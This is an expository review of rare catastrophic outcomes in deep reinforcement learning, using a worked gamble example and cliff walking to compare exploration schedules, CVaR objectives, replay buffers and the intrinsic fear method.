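# Rare catastrophic outcomes in deep reinforcement learning: exploration schedules and risk-aware objectives

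## Rare catastrophes and the average-return objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, which lets the program handle inputs such as video frames that are too varied to list in a table. Engineers have applied it to video games, board games, robot control and the hedging of financial options. The usual objective is to maximize the average reward, which works well when the possible outcomes of a decision are similar but less well when one decision in a thousand ends in catastrophe. The program may never encounter the catastrophe in training, and even if it does, the average reward may still be high.

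A rare catastrophe is an outcome with very low probability and a loss far larger than ordinary rewards. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use almost the same definition, "very low frequency but very high severity", and give financial ruin, damage to health and accidents as examples. Two related terms have different meanings. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, define a "black swan" in an unchanging environment as a state-action pair that people believe is impossible but that has a small positive probability, and whose loss they underestimate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call performance catastrophic when the expected return falls far below what it would have been with no agent at all. Under this definition,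 a disaster too rare to lower the expected return that far would not count.

### The agent and its estimates

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and observes a new state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run of the task), usually with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. A value function gives the expected return from a state, and an action-value function, written Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s. A risk-neutral agent maximises the expected return, regardless of how much returns vary around it.

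Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q, and trained it on seven Atari games from screen images. Each training update moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest Q that the network assigns to any action in the next state. Each target comes from one sampled outcome, and the network averages over outcomes only by taking many small steps towards different targets, so an outcome that never occurs in the sample does not affect the estimate. During training, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, with random actions becoming rarer over time.

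DQN also keeps a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which it draws random batches for its updates. The buffer lets DQN use a rare experience in more than one update, which *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists as an advantage. But the 2013 system kept only the most recent million frames and sampled them uniformly, so a transition that ended in disaster was no more likely to enter a batch than an uneventful one. Because scores differ widely between games, Mnih and colleagues also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent could then not distinguish rewards of different size.

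### One gamble, two faults

In a simple example, an agent makes one choice and the episode ends, so the return equals the reward. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.999 and −L otherwise.

Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a risky action returns 2 with probability 0.999 and loses 500 with probability 0.001. The risky action's average return is 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 500 = 1.498, so a risk-neutral agent that knows the odds will always choose it. That choice is correct under the objective its designer chose. More data or a larger network would not change it, so if a loss of 500 is unacceptable, the problem is the objective.

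Now let L be 2,000. The average drops to 1.998 − 2 = −0.002, and the safe action wins on risk-neutral terms too. An agent that still gambles has failed to learn. (The two actions tie at L = 998.)

The chance that 1,000 risky draws pass without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. In those runs the sample average is exactly 2, whatever the value of L. The agent needs about 3,000 risky draws to bring the chance of seeing no catastrophe down to 5%.

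Sampling error can also make the gamble look worse than it is. With L = 500, about 26% of runs of 1,000 draws contain two or more catastrophes, and two are enough to lower the sample average to 0.996. An agent that acted on that average would reject a gamble that its objective favours. The standard error of the average after 1,000 draws is about 0.5, as large as the gap between the two actions.

The 2013 DQN clips rewards, which turns both ordinary payoffs in this example into 1 and the catastrophe into −1. The risky action then averages 0.998 and the safe action 1, regardless of whether L is 500 or 2,000. The safe action therefore has the slightly higher average in both cases, although it is the right risk-neutral choice only for L = 2,000.

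In longer tasks, an agent may forget to avoid even a catastrophe it has already experienced. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that DQN kept revisiting catastrophic states in toy problems for as long as it continued to learn.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) distinguished accidents that a wrong objective would cause even with infinite data from accidents that happen when the objective is right but there is too little data. They listed risk-sensitive criteria as a remedy for rare catastrophic events, and noted that nobody had yet tested those criteria with deep networks.

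### Averaging the worst outcomes

An objective that gives catastrophes more weight requires a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. The most common measure in this literature is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is called the risk level. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean over all outcomes, so the agent is risk-neutral.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, gave a form of the definition that holds for any distribution, under the name expected shortfall and with the sign reversed so that losses come out positive. For returns it reads:

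CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(p) dp, with p running from 0 to α

Here F⁻¹(p) is the quantile function, the smallest return x such that at least a fraction p of outcomes are no better than x. For a sample, the calculation amounts to averaging the worst fraction α of the returns.

For the risky action with L = 500 and α = 1%, the catastrophe fills only 0.1% of the distribution. Ordinary payoffs of 2 fill the other 0.9% of the worst 1%. So

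CVaR(1%) = (0.001 × (−500) + 0.009 × 2) / 0.01 = −48.2

The safe action always returns 1, so its CVaR is 1 at every risk level. The gamble's CVaR at 1% is −48.2, a weighted average with one tenth of the weight on −500 and nine tenths on 2, so an agent that maximises CVaR at that level refuses the gamble. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits the general weighted-average rule for discrete distributions to the operations researchers Rockafellar and Uryasev.

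Discrete outcomes need this care because the obvious shortcuts give absurd answers here. Value at risk, which banks had adopted as standard by 2001, uses only the quantile. The 1% quantile of the risky action is 2 for any L, so ranking by that quantile favours the gamble even when the loss is a million. Acerbi and Tasche object that value at risk marks where the worst cases begin but ignores how severe they are. Another shortcut is to average all returns at or below the quantile. Since no payoff exceeds 2, this averages the entire distribution and gives the ordinary mean of 1.498.

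| | Safe action | Risky, L = 500 | Risky, L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1 | 1.498 | −0.002 |
| 1% quantile | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR at α = 1% | 1 | −48.2 | −198.2 |
| Mean of 1,000 draws with no catastrophe | 1 | 2 | 2 |

It takes little risk aversion to refuse the gamble at L = 500. For any α of at least 0.1%, the CVaR of the risky action is 2 − 0.502/α, which is below 1 when α is below about one half. At α = 10%, the CVaR is −3.02. Below α = 0.1%, it stays at −500 because the worst outcomes are then all catastrophes.

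Those values assume that the agent knows the distribution. An agent that works from a thousand clean draws computes a CVaR of 2 at every risk level and gambles. Davar and colleagues make the same point about real data: extreme outcomes may lie outside the observed range because they have not happened yet. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, add that the more extreme the level, the fewer observations bear on the estimate. (Their α is a confidence level on losses, so their 99% corresponds to a risk level of 1% here.)

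A one-step gamble also leaves out a difficulty that arises in longer tasks. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of a return depends on the entire trajectory. It does not split at each step into a reward plus the value of the next state, the decomposition DQN relies on. Methods that learn the whole distribution of returns provide some of the missing information, but they do not restore that decomposition by themselves.

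### Chance and ignorance

The two faults correspond roughly to two kinds of uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard account of both. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, as in a coin toss, and remains however much data one gathers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In the paper's example, someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin toss, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

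An agent that knows the risky action loses 500 with probability 0.001 still cannot tell whether the next draw will be the bad one. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a risk-averse objective such as CVaR is one way to account for it. If the agent knows only that it has drawn the risky action 1,000 times and received 2 every time, it does not know whether a loss is possible, how likely it is, or how large it would be. This uncertainty is epistemic, and the estimated average of 2.000 gives no indication of it.

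Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a Bayesian argument that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty need not matter to a decision, because an agent forced to choose once can combine both into a single probability. The argument weakens when the agent can postpone the decision or act to learn more. A reinforcement learning agent chooses repeatedly, and each choice also determines what data it gets.

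The textbook claim that epistemic uncertainty "shrinks with data" holds only when the data are informative about what is unknown. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which it never shrinks. A hidden bit determines the outcome in one region, but every training example comes from another region, where outcomes are fair coin flips regardless of the bit. No number of these examples provides any information about the bit, although a single observation from the first region would identify it exactly. An agent that has settled on the safe action is in a similar position, because even a million further payoffs of 1 would provide no information about the gamble.

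The running example is harder than Young's simplest case because a single risky draw would reveal very little. Young also treats a mixed case, in which a small share of the data comes from the informative region and the number of samples required is inversely proportional to that share. Similarly, if the agent in the gamble takes the risky action on 1% of its steps, it needs 300,000 steps to collect the 3,000 risky draws that make observing at least one catastrophe likely.

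### Harm in training and harm in use

On average, 3,000 risky draws also include three catastrophes, and in this example the agent gets direct evidence of a catastrophe only when one occurs.

Whether catastrophes during training are acceptable depends on where the agent trains. *Trial without Error* (2017) observes that researchers do not mind if an agent dies millions of times while learning to master an Atari game. Its experiments therefore had to designate certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Repeated failures would not be acceptable from an agent learning on a real power grid. Safe reinforcement learning therefore has two aims, which *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes as avoiding catastrophic failures "either during learning or deployment".

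Harm in training is the damage an agent does while it learns, and harm in use is the damage done by its finished policy. A low level of one does not guarantee a low level of the other. An agent can take the risky action 1,000 times in training without a catastrophe, estimate its value at 2, and then cause about 1,000 catastrophes over a million choices in use. Another agent can cause three catastrophes in a simulator, settle on the safe action, and never cause one outside it. A method that reduces catastrophes in training by keeping the agent away from the risky action may leave it with no evidence for judging that action later.

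Researchers have tried three kinds of intervention. The first changes what the agent samples, either by adjusting the schedule of random exploration or by making disasters more frequent in simulation and in the replay buffer. This can stop the agent from gambling at L = 2,000, but it doesn't change what a risk-neutral agent does at L = 500. The second replaces the mean with CVaR in the agent's objective, which fixes the L = 500 case provided that the data contain the catastrophe. The third has the agent estimate how uncertain its values are and act on that estimate. The designer must then choose between penalizing poorly known actions, which may prevent the first disaster, and rewarding the agent for exploring them, which tends to bring it sooner.

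## Undirected exploration schedules

The simplest way to change what an agent samples is to change how often it acts at random. An exploration schedule sets that rate in advance for all of training. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, class exploration as undirected when the agent picks exploratory actions at random, without using knowledge of which states or actions it would learn most from. Designers mostly use undirected exploration to help agents find rewards, but it also determines how often an agent tries an action that can end in disaster.

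### The formulas

An epsilon-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The random action is usually drawn from all actions, including the highest-valued one, so with two actions the agent takes the lower-valued one on a fraction ε/2 of its steps.

Linear decay lowers ε by the same amount at every step, from a starting value ε₀ to a final value ε₁ over T steps:

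ε(t) = ε₀ − (ε₀ − ε₁) × t/T for t ≤ T, and ε(t) = ε₁ afterwards

Mnih and colleagues used this form for the original DQN. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it at 0.1 for the remaining nine million, so the agent took more random actions after the decline than during it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a study of how researchers test agents on Atari games, also lowered ε over a million frames in its DQN experiments, but to 0.01.

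Exponential decay lowers ε by the same proportion at every step. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a version that meets both chosen endpoints:

ε(t) = ε₀ × (ε₁/ε₀)^(t/T)

Another version multiplies ε by a fixed factor until ε reaches a floor. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), which simulates scheduling in a children's heart-ultrasound unit, multiplies ε by 0.9995 each episode, so ε falls from 1 to a floor of 0.01 by about episode 9,200 of 30,000.

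Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, ties the probability of each action to its estimate:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b

Softmax choices go from nearly random to nearly greedy as β increases, so a softmax schedule raises β over time. Softmax and epsilon-greedy behave very differently after a catastrophe. At β = 1, a softmax agent that rates the risky action at 2 and the safe one at 1 chooses the risky action 73% of the time. If a catastrophe lowers the risky estimate to −198.2, the probability of choosing it again falls below 10⁻⁸⁶. With the same two actions, epsilon-greedy keeps choosing the risky one with probability ε/2, however low its estimate.

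When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the agent can add random noise to the action its policy proposes. Aenugu (2020), in *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning*, describes a variant in which the noise depends on the state and stays the same each time the agent visits that state within an episode. A schedule sets the size of the noise. With small noise, the agent tries only actions close to the proposed one, so it may not sample a hazard far from the current policy.

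### How often and when

An epsilon-greedy agent with K actions tries any given action at least ε/K of the time, and the sum of ε/K over all training steps is the expected number of forced tries of that action. In the two-action example, ε averages 0.505 under a linear schedule from 1 to 0.01 and 0.215 under an exponential schedule over the same range. Forcing the 3,000 tries of the risky action that make a catastrophe likely therefore takes about 12,000 steps with the linear schedule and about 28,000 with the exponential one. The exponential schedule also explores earlier, with half of its random actions in the first 15% of training, compared with the first 30% for the linear schedule.

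With more actions, random exploration tries each one less often. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) trained DQN with ε falling from 1 to 0.05 over 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of training, using ten random seeds for each schedule. The schedule made no difference with 64 joint actions, but slower decay helped with 1,024, even though the schedules' total amounts of random action differ by only about 9%. The experiment concerned whether the agent had tried enough of the actions, but finding a rare outcome requires many tries of the same action. At an average ε of 0.5, random exploration needs about six million steps to select one particular action 3,000 times when there are 1,024 to choose from.

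In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) require the agent to take every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, yet become greedy in the limit. They prove that ε = c/n(s) meets both conditions, where n(s) counts visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes epsilon-greedy with ε tending to zero as meeting these conditions, but that holds only if ε falls slowly enough. If ε = 0.9999^t at step t, the agent takes only about 10,000 random actions however long it runs.

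Even a schedule that meets both conditions may explore too little to find a rare catastrophe. Under ε = c/n(s), exploration makes an agent that prefers the safe action take the risky one at most about seven times in its first million steps.

### Relapse after a catastrophe

Take L = 2,000, so that the safe action is the right choice even for a risk-neutral agent. The agent uses tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each state-action pair and updates it after every step:

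Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the step size, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The example has no next state, so with η = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the reward.

Suppose the agent has rated the risky action at 2 after a run of ordinary payoffs, and keeps ε at 0.1. One catastrophe changes the estimate to

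0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2,000) = −198.2

(This equals the CVaR at α = 1% only because both calculations happen to put a tenth of the weight on the loss.) The agent switches to the safe action, which it rates at 1. It still takes the risky action on 5% of its steps, and each payoff of 2 closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After n such payoffs the estimate is

Q = 2 − 200.2 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is 0.97 after 50 payoffs and 1.07 after 51. If the agent makes one risky draw in every twenty steps, 51 draws take about 1,020 steps, and there is a 95% chance that none of them causes another catastrophe. The agent then makes risky draws on 95% of its steps until the next catastrophe, which comes after another 1,000 risky draws on average.

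This relapse occurs even when the agent stores its value estimates in a table, and neural networks can add further forgetting. The cause is the constant step size, which reduces the weight of every past outcome by a tenth at each new draw. A much larger loss delays the relapse relatively little. The agent returns to the gamble after 38 clean draws if it lost 500, and after 110 if it lost a million.

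A step size of 1/n, where n counts draws of the action, would make the estimate a true average. After a catastrophe on the thousandth draw, the agent would need 1,003 clean draws to relapse. Those draws would take about 20,000 steps, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would be catastrophic. The proof by Singh and colleagues requires step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, which is true of 1/n but not of a constant 0.1.

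A lower ε also delays the relapse, because the agent collects fewer of the lucky payoffs that raise the estimate. The figures below come from the same calculation with different constant values of ε.

| Constant ε | Steps to relapse, if no further catastrophe | Share of steps on which the agent prefers the gamble | Average steps between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,020 | 50% | 2,000 |
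| 0.01 | 10,200 | 9% | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 102,000 | 1% | 100,000 |

The lowest ε appears to work best at L = 2,000, but it hurts the agent at L = 500, where the gamble has the higher mean. One catastrophe lowers the agent's estimate of the gamble to −48.2, and at ε = 0.01 the agent then avoids it for about 7,600 steps. As a result, it prefers the gamble on only about 11% of its steps, even though the gamble is the better action under its own objective. The low ε makes the agent avoid the gamble in both cases, so its success at L = 2,000 does not reflect a correct estimate of the odds.

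### When epsilon reaches zero

If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps and the estimated value of the risky action is already 2, the agent takes that action about 750 times. In 47% of runs no catastrophe occurs, so the estimate is still 2 when the schedule ends, and the agent takes the risky action at every step from then on.

If the designer freezes the policy for use, the agent keeps gambling after every catastrophe. If the agent continues to update its table instead, the first catastrophe lowers the gamble's estimated value to −198.2, and the agent never gambles again because it no longer takes random actions.

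If ε reaches zero just after a catastrophe, the agent immediately settles on the safe action and keeps to it. This is the right policy for L = 2,000, although it rests on one recent draw, but for L = 500 the risky action has the higher mean. An agent trained for a long time at ε = 0.1 and then frozen at an arbitrary step is about equally likely to end up with the safe or the risky action. Two training runs with the same schedule can therefore produce opposite policies because a single catastrophe came a few hundred steps earlier in one of them.

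Singh and colleagues describe a general trade-off. If exploration decays, an agent's actions can converge to the best ones, but it adapts more slowly. Persistent exploration keeps the agent adaptable but prevents it from ever fully settling on the best actions. It can also cause rare catastrophes when the trained agent is in use. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluation usually runs with a small ε or none, depending on the benchmark. An agent with correct estimates for L = 2,000 that still acts with ε = 0.01 takes the risky action once in 200 choices, and so causes a catastrophe about once in 200,000.

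### Cliff walking

In cliff walking, a standard grid problem, the agent's own random steps cause the disaster, rather than chance in the environment as in the gamble. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with ten cliff squares between them. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and a step onto the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

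Q-learning learns the route along the edge because its update uses the highest estimate in the next state, as if the agent would act greedily from then on, and a greedy agent never falls. But the agent also explores while it gathers data. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, it steps over the edge with probability 0.025 on each of 11 exposed squares, so about one attempt in four ends in a fall.

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, whether greedy or random. Its target is r + γ Q(s′, a′). The estimates along the edge therefore include the losses caused by the agent's own random moves. Falls alone lose roughly 24 points per attempt, while the detour adds four steps, so SARSA learns to walk further from the cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows that,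 at ε = 0.3, the Q-learning agent learns to move right above the cliff and the SARSA agent learns to stay a safe distance away.

SARSA is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its exploration. The best action can change with the exploration rate. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9, in which moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9 without exploration. If half of all actions are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, and moving left becomes the better action.

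Other methods can learn the same caution for different reasons. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compared three methods on a cliff task with ε = 0.1. Expected SARSA, another on-policy method, quickly learned to avoid the cliff. G-learning, an off-policy method introduced in the paper, was even better at avoiding it because the policy it evaluates favours routes far from the cliff early in learning.

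SARSA stops preferring the detour if ε decays gradually to zero while learning continues. When every action is greedy, the SARSA and Q-learning updates are identical, and under the conditions above SARSA converges to the optimal values, which favour the path along the edge. If learning and exploration stop together instead, the learned values still favour the detour. It then adds four steps per trip and prevents no falls, provided that the deployed agent executes its actions exactly. If motors or wheels slip in use, the detour is useful, but a Q-learning agent trained with those slips would have learned about them too.

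Reducing exploration alone removes much of the harm in the cliff-walking task. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared a constant ε of 0.1 with ε = 1/√n(s) for several variants of Q-learning. Every variant earned higher returns under the decaying schedule, and the differences between variants almost vanished.

That remedy does not work for the gamble. A step off the cliff always causes a fall, so a greedy agent can learn from one fall to avoid all later ones. A risky draw usually does not reveal the danger. SARSA does not help either, because with a single choice there is no next action to consider, so its update is the same as Q-learning's.

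### The case for schedules and the case against

Schedules remain popular because they require little design work. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, note that many successes of deep reinforcement learning, from Atari games to data-centre cooling, relied on simple random exploration. They consider epsilon-greedy useful because its exploration rule does not depend on what the agent has learned, so a bad estimate cannot distort it, and because it gives every sequence of actions a nonzero probability.

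Choosing a random action also takes almost no computation, which is why *TempoNet* (2026), a system that schedules computing tasks against hard deadlines, uses epsilon-greedy. Random exploration is useful for finding rare catastrophes because the designer does not need to list or model the hazards. Given enough steps, it will sample a hazard that nobody anticipated.

Undirected exploration learns about a hazard by causing the accident. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can select unsafe actions repeatedly, which is an obvious concern for robots. Epsilon-greedy gives an action with an estimated value of −198.2 the same share of random tries as one rated just below the best. This is a nearly decisive objection to using undirected exploration when an agent trains on a machine that can hurt people.

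Designers can exclude actions known to be dangerous from the random draw. The agent in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* draws only from the actions that are valid in the current state, and training sets the values of invalid actions to minus infinity. A similar mask could block dangerous actions, but someone must know which actions to block, and the main attraction of undirected exploration is that it doesn't require such knowledge.

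There is also no schedule that suits every task. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, tried several on CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole. Among the exponential schedules, a factor of 0.9999 earned the most. Slower decay left the agent acting at random too often, and faster decay left it stuck with a poor policy. Inverse decay had the highest average reward among the other schedules, but results varied so much between runs that they did not call it optimal. They concluded that the choice depends heavily on the task. CartPole has no rare, very large loss, so even a clear winner there would say little about catastrophes. (The same sensitivity makes a poorly tuned ε an unfair baseline for rival methods.)

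### Adaptive and temporally extended variants

Some rules base the exploration rate on the data. The schedule ε = 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, does this in a limited way, since the agent explores more in newly reached states than in familiar ones. However, ε falls by the same amount whether the agent took safe or risky actions on those visits.

Value-difference based exploration, which Amin and colleagues list among the extensions of epsilon-greedy, raises ε when the agent's value estimates change a lot and lowers it when they change little. In the running example, this would work badly both before and after a catastrophe. The estimates settle at 2 and 1 before the first catastrophe, so ε falls although the agent has not yet seen the outcome that matters. The catastrophe then moves an estimate by 200, which raises ε sharply. At ε = 1, the agent would collect the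 51 payoffs needed for a relapse in about 102 steps instead of 1,020.

The more recent *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, 2025) chooses the rate schedule that minimizes Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall from the best choice, averaged over prior beliefs about the problem. The method revises the rate as data arrive. In experiments with recommendation data, it matched or beat the best hand-made rule in each setting, and the best schedule depended strongly on how batch sizes varied over time. However, a poor recommendation does little harm. For catastrophes, the method would need prior beliefs that include them, and it would still select the gamble at L = 500 because it minimizes an average.

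Temporally extended exploration changes what the agent does when it explores. Under ordinary epsilon-greedy with K actions, the probability of k particular exploratory actions in a row is (ε/K)^k, so the agent rarely strays far from its current policy. Dabney and colleagues have the agent pick a random action and repeat it for n steps, where the probability of each n is proportional to 1/n². They tested this on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a deep agent descended from DQN. The median score relative to humans rose from 16.44 to 17.77, while using a method that rewards novelty instead lowered it to 11.14.

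Longer excursions reach distant hazards as well as distant rewards. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than plain epsilon-greedy on grids with many "mines" that end the episode. In cliff walking, three downward steps from the top row take the agent over the cliff. At ε = 0.1, the chance per step of starting three exploratory downward steps in a row is about 0.0016% under plain epsilon-greedy and 0.6% with repeated actions, almost 400 times higher. A SARSA agent's detour away from the cliff therefore protects it much less against repeated random steps than against single ones.

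## Keeping rare catastrophes in the training data

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops producing examples of it. If the agent stores its values in a table, this does little harm, because the estimate for an action changes only when the agent takes that action. The relapse in the two-action example therefore needed 51 lucky payoffs. A neural network can relapse without lucky payoffs, because all its estimates depend on the same weights. Each update that improves the estimate for a common state also shifts the estimates for states the agent no longer visits, and the agent collects no new data to correct them. Researchers call any such loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

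### How the disaster drops out of training

A replay buffer slows forgetting by mixing old transitions into each batch, but a standard buffer discards its oldest entries once it is full. If the agent draws a batch of 32 transitions from a full buffer after every step, it uses each transition 32 times on average before discarding it. A larger buffer spreads those uses over more steps but does not increase their number.

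Even a network that fits its data perfectly can learn the wrong value for the gamble if the buffer contains no catastrophes. If L = 2,000 and the agent has settled on the safe action but explores with ε = 0.001, it makes a risky draw on 0.05% of its steps. A buffer of a million transitions then holds about 500 risky draws, with a 61% chance that none is a catastrophe. A network trained on a buffer without catastrophes values the gamble at 2, so the agent starts gambling again.

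Zachary Lipton and colleagues point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that even if an agent stores every transition and samples uniformly from them, the states a good policy avoids become a vanishing share of the data as training continues.

A recent parking experiment shows the link between an agent's replay buffer and what it remembers. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. They compared PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates; Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment; and SAC, which keeps a replay buffer, here of a million transitions. PPO and Drama forgot how to park in the first layout as soon as training on the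 second began. SAC remembered until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had overwritten roughly half of the first layout's transitions.

Agents that met the layouts in random order learned each about as well as agents trained on that layout alone, so the networks had enough capacity to learn all four skills. Nolle and colleagues also tried PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. At best, this improved the average change in performance on earlier tasks only from −0.904 to −0.764. Their tasks changed over time. In the gamble, only the agent's behaviour changes, but the effect on the buffer is the same.

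*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that Q-learning agents with small buffers forgot the most, but that very large buffers brought back outdated transitions and slowed learning, so intermediate sizes worked best. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) instead keeps a short buffer of recent transitions and condenses older ones into a small representative set. On a pinball task this matched a recent buffer 50 times larger, although a set chosen to represent typical data might still omit a single disaster. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, reduced forgetting by using activation functions whose gradients are mostly zero, so that each update changes fewer of the network's other estimates.

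### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed an early remedy specifically for catastrophes. They illustrated the problem with a toy task called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each action moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player earns more by standing higher up, towards the right. If the player passes either end, they fall off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. A DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right, and the player fell.

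The intrinsic fear method adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates F(s), the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. The number k is called the fear radius. After a catastrophe, the agent puts the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer stays small enough to keep every state.

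The agent then subtracts a penalty from the usual Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, b) − λ F(s′)

Here λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty and grows from zero to its full value early in training. The Q-network can still drift. But when its policy drifts towards the edge, states near the edge re-enter the training batches with a penalty attached, and the estimates fall before the player does. (Since half of every batch consists of danger states, F will usually overstate the true probability. It works better as a warning signal than as a forecast.)

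A penalty could make the agent too cautious, so Lipton and colleagues proved a bound on the return it loses. They assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task visits danger states with probability at most ε (unrelated to the exploration rate). Under these assumptions, an agent that is optimal under the penalized rewards loses at most λε of average reward in the original task. The best original policy incurs an average penalty of at most λε, so the best penalized score is at least that policy's average reward minus λε. Removing the penalties can only raise the score of the policy that achieves it.

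The bound is tight when a good policy gains nothing by going near danger. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the average reward cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%. That condition may be hard to meet in a task where the reward keeps rising up to the edge. The theorem also limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes. A second theorem covers errors in the fear model, whose effect shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

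Intrinsic fear worked well on the toy tasks. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. Agents with a fear model did far better, but only when the fear radius was long enough. With a short radius, some runs failed repeatedly because the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The final experiments used a radius of 20.

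The Atari results were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and tested three games with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in the available time while the fearful agent learned to cross. Much of the gain there therefore came from guidance towards the goal. In Seaquest, a submarine game, reward rose but the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggested that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. This is a weakness in a safety method, since λ only sets a penalty, which the agent will accept when the reward is high enough.

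Intrinsic fear would add little in the two-action gamble because the catastrophe follows directly from the choice. With no earlier danger state to detect, the method could only add its penalty to the loss itself.

### Replaying and reweighting

A simpler idea is to replay the catastrophes more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this on their toy tasks and found no improvement over the plain DQN. They concluded that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone. Extra replay plausibly failed because replaying a fall corrects the value of the last step, whereas the agent has to turn back several steps earlier. They reported the test in a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence against replay in general.

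More frequent replay also distorts the average. If catastrophes make up 10% of the risky draws in training and L = 500, the agent estimates the gamble at

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 500 = −48.2

and refuses it, although the true mean is 1.498. This is also the gamble's CVaR at 1%. In fact, for this two-outcome gamble, drawing the catastrophe with any probability q above its natural rate gives the CVaR at α = 0.001/q. Uncorrected oversampling makes the agent risk-averse without anyone having chosen a risk level.

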